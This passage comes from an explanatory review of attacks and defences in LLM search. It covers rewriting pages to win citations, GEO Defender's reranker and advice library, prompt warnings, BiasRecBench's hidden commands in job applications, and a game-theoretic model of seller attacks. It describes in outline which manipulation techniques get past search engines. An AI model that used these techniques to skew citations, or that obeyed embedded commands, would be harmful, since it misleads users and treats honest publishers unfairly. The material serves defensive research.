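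If the adapter changes nothing, ℓ is 0.69. If it lowers the rewrite's score by 10 points relative to the original, ℓ falls to 0.31. Because the difference is multiplied by 0.1, training continues to reward large shifts. The loss measures only the shift towards the original, so it can fall even when the rewrite still scores higher.

Some rewritten pages still reach the answering model, so Li and colleagues also give that model a library of written advice. Each entry describes a warning sign, the evidence that should clear an honest page, and the cases in which the advice applies. It then tells the model to use the page normally, keep it as a fallback or leave it out. The team built the library in four rounds:

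1. The answering model writes answers to training questions, and the team records its reasons for using or rejecting each source.
2. An LLM compares the answers that avoided the rewritten page and kept the honest ones with those that failed.
3. That LLM proposes entries to add, revise, merge or delete, and a simple program checks that the changes are valid.

The library starts from six controlled examples, and each later round adds ten cases. The method does not change the answering model's weights, so it also works with commercial models that a platform can access only through an interface.

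Training used 36 examples from 12 queries and three rewriting methods. The test used 88 other queries and seven methods, four of them new to the system. The table compares GEO Defender with two baselines, no defence and a plain warning in the prompt. Attack success is the share of answers that cite the rewritten page. Retention is the number of citations to honest pages, as a percentage of the number in a reference answer written from the unedited pages.

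| Model | Attack success: none | Warning | GEO Defender | Retention: none | Warning | GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9% | 48.4% | 5.5% | 88.8% | 87.9% | 105.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.4% | 49.0% | 5.2% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.8% | 50.3% | 7.5% | 86.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.1% | 50.8% | 7.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 103.8% |
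| Average | 50.3% | 47.0% | 6.2% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 94.1% |

GEO Defender cut attack success from 50.3% to 6.2%, whereas a perplexity filter had almost no effect. GEO Defender's 94.1% retention of honest pages understates its performance, because the reference answers count the unedited target as an honest page but its rewritten version no longer counts, so some loss is expected even without a defence. A judge model found almost no average difference in quality between the defended and reference answers. Only GPT-5.5's answers became measurably worse, by 0.12 on a scale from −2 to 2.

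On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone lowered attack success to 10.1% and kept 98.8% of honest citations. The advice alone lowered attack success to 10.4% but kept only 78.0% of honest citations. A platform that mainly wants to avoid losing honest citations could therefore use the reranker without the advice.

### What the fall to 6.2% means

The attack success rate doesn't show how much the rewriting helped, because the models might have cited the original pages too, and the study's appendix doesn't report how often they cite unedited pages. It does report that 345 of the 616 rewritten pages (56%) reached the top five without a defence, little more than the half expected by chance. On average, the models then cited about 90% of the rewritten pages they received. If they cite unedited pages as often, the rewriting may have contributed little to the 50.3% success rate.

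GEO Defender makes a rewritten page much less likely to be cited than an ordinary one. A defence that only cancelled the benefit of rewriting would return the page to the citation rate of its original, which was probably well above 6.2%. The fall to 6.2% therefore doesn't show that GEO Defender removed a 44-point advantage.

A platform may want a deceptive page to almost disappear from the answers, but the rewrites in this test were meant to keep the original facts. An honest publisher who used the same rewriting tool would almost disappear too. GEO Defender is in effect a detector with hidden verdicts, so the publisher would get no notice and have nothing to appeal.

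The reranker trained on originals paired with automatic rewrites, so it may also have learned to demote prose that sounds LLM-written. Classifiers made this mistake in Chu and colleagues' benchmark. Li and colleagues did not separately test honest pages that an LLM had only polished, so the harm to their publishers is unknown.

### Warning the model

The warning in the table told the answering model to consider whether any wording seemed designed to manipulate source selection. It also advised the model to prefer claims supported by other results and not to cite a page just because it was polished. Average attack success fell by only 3.3 points.

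The warning affected GPT-5.5 the most, but didn't make it better at telling rewritten pages from honest ones. Its citations of each fell by 20%.

Warnings worked better in BiasRecBench, where Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore popularity, check claims of authority, discount brand names and treat embedded instructions as information. Adding a claim of high sales to a weaker product lowered accuracy by 19.5 points without the warning and 8.5 with it. Adding a prestigious affiliation to a weaker paper lowered accuracy by 10 points without the warning and 3.5 with it. Hiding a command in a job application lowered accuracy by 20.5 points without the warning, but accuracy rose by 0.5 points with it.

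Two differences may explain the contrast. The BiasRecBench prompt named the cues the researchers had added, while the warning to the search models was general. A model can also safely ignore the BiasRecBench cues, but not the statistics and citations in a rewritten web page. Even the specific prompt removed only a little over half the effect of sales claims, and Tang and colleagues tested it on one model from 2024.

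### What deployed search engines already filter out

The LLM search engines that Chen and colleagues tested blocked nearly all old-fashioned spam, often without identifying it as spam. For each technique, the table shows the average share of the 200 websites using it that never appeared among an answer's sources.

| Technique | What the operator does | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic confusion | Mixes copied legitimate text with an illicit promotion | 99.58% |
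| Cloaking | Shows one page to search engines and another to visitors | 99.84% |
| Redirection | Exploits a trusted site to forward visitors elsewhere | 99.96% |
| Link farm | Links many low-quality sites to each other | 99.96% |
| Keyword stuffing | Fills the page with popular search terms | 100% |

Part of this protection is accidental. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries, and in 69% of those cases it had wrongly treated the query as a statement. The engines also reword queries, which helps. When the researchers entered the reworded queries into Google, 98% of them no longer returned the spam site, because its operator had optimised it for the original wording.

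The protection also varies by engine. Komo, a small commercial engine, cited about 4.5% of the semantic confusion sites, roughly ten times the average. The tests used early versions of the engines, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, so current products may behave differently.

To find out what does get through, the team built 450 websites, 50 for each of seven new techniques and each of two comparison groups. Every site promoted a different brand of the same type of product. The researchers told the engines to search only these sites and asked for recommendations.

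Sites with paragraphs half the usual length made up 11% of the total, but 30% of the sites Komo retrieved and 41% of those it cited. Sites stuffed with likely rewordings of the query made up 24% of retrieved sites and 27% of cited ones, while unmodified sites made up 8% and 2%. Komo neither retrieved nor cited any sites that used semantic confusion. Results differed between engines, and Open WebUI cited no sites at all. The engines could search only the test sites, so the experiment shows which of these pages they favor, but not whether the pages would surface among real competitors.

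Search engines could plausibly penalise query stuffing, but short paragraphs are ordinary good formatting, so a filter against them would mostly punish publishers who write readable pages.

### When sellers refrain from attacking

A defence also changes what sellers gain from manipulation. Nestaas and colleagues claim that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, based on tests in which Bing and Perplexity chose among four competing products. A seller gained by attacking no matter how many rivals were already doing so, but when several sellers attacked, all of them received fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when it found several attacks.

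Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analysed when sellers in this position would hold back. In the model, two identical sellers share a market worth 1 in every round, and each decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. If both attacks succeed, the answers get worse and the market shrinks to *β*. Each seller's expected profit is:

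| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller refrains | 1/2 | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| Seller attacks | 1/2 + *p*/2 − *c* | 1/2 − (1 − *β*)*p*²/2 − *c* |

Suppose that the first attack leads both sellers to attack in every later round. They then refrain only if they care enough about the future:

*δ* ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²)

Here *δ* is how much a seller values profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. Higher costs make restraint easier, but lowering *p* has no consistent effect. With *c* = 0.05, *β* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.55, the sellers refrain when attacks succeed 90% of the time, because endless mutual attacks would ruin the market. They attack when the success rate is 50%, because mutual attacks then do less damage. They refrain again once the rate falls below about 33%.

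The model has no separate term for being caught, so a detector matters mainly because it lowers *p*. If attacks succeed 90% of the time and the detector cancels 44% of them, *p* falls to 0.5, and sellers who had refrained begin to attack. The detector would have to cancel about 64% to stop them. Hu also shows that limiting *p* can have no effect when sellers choose how strong an attack to make. In this example the most profitable success rate is 51%, so lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% doesn't reduce sellers' maximum profit.

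The first of these results depends on how sellers retaliate. If a seller answers an attack with a single attack and then stops, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 2*c*/*p*, so with a fixed cost, a lower success rate always makes restraint easier. Hu also assumes that sellers can see each other's attacks, which Hu describes as the best case for cooperation. Real sellers see only rankings and citations, and they usually have many rivals.

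Hu recommends penalties that apply whether or not an attack succeeds, and the example shows why. If a detector only cancels an attack's gain, as paraphrasing roughly does, it must catch 89% of attacks for an attack to lose money in the round it is launched. If a flagged seller also loses all sales for that round, catching 42% is enough.

Penalties matter most for cheap edits, such as LLM rewrites, which cost a seller almost nothing. In Hu's model, even if a free rewrite succeeds just 5% of the time, sellers refrain only if *δ* is at least 0.96. Making such rewrites less effective does little to discourage them, so the platform has to penalize them. To do that, it must identify the manipulated pages, and any honest sellers it flags by mistake would receive the same penalty.
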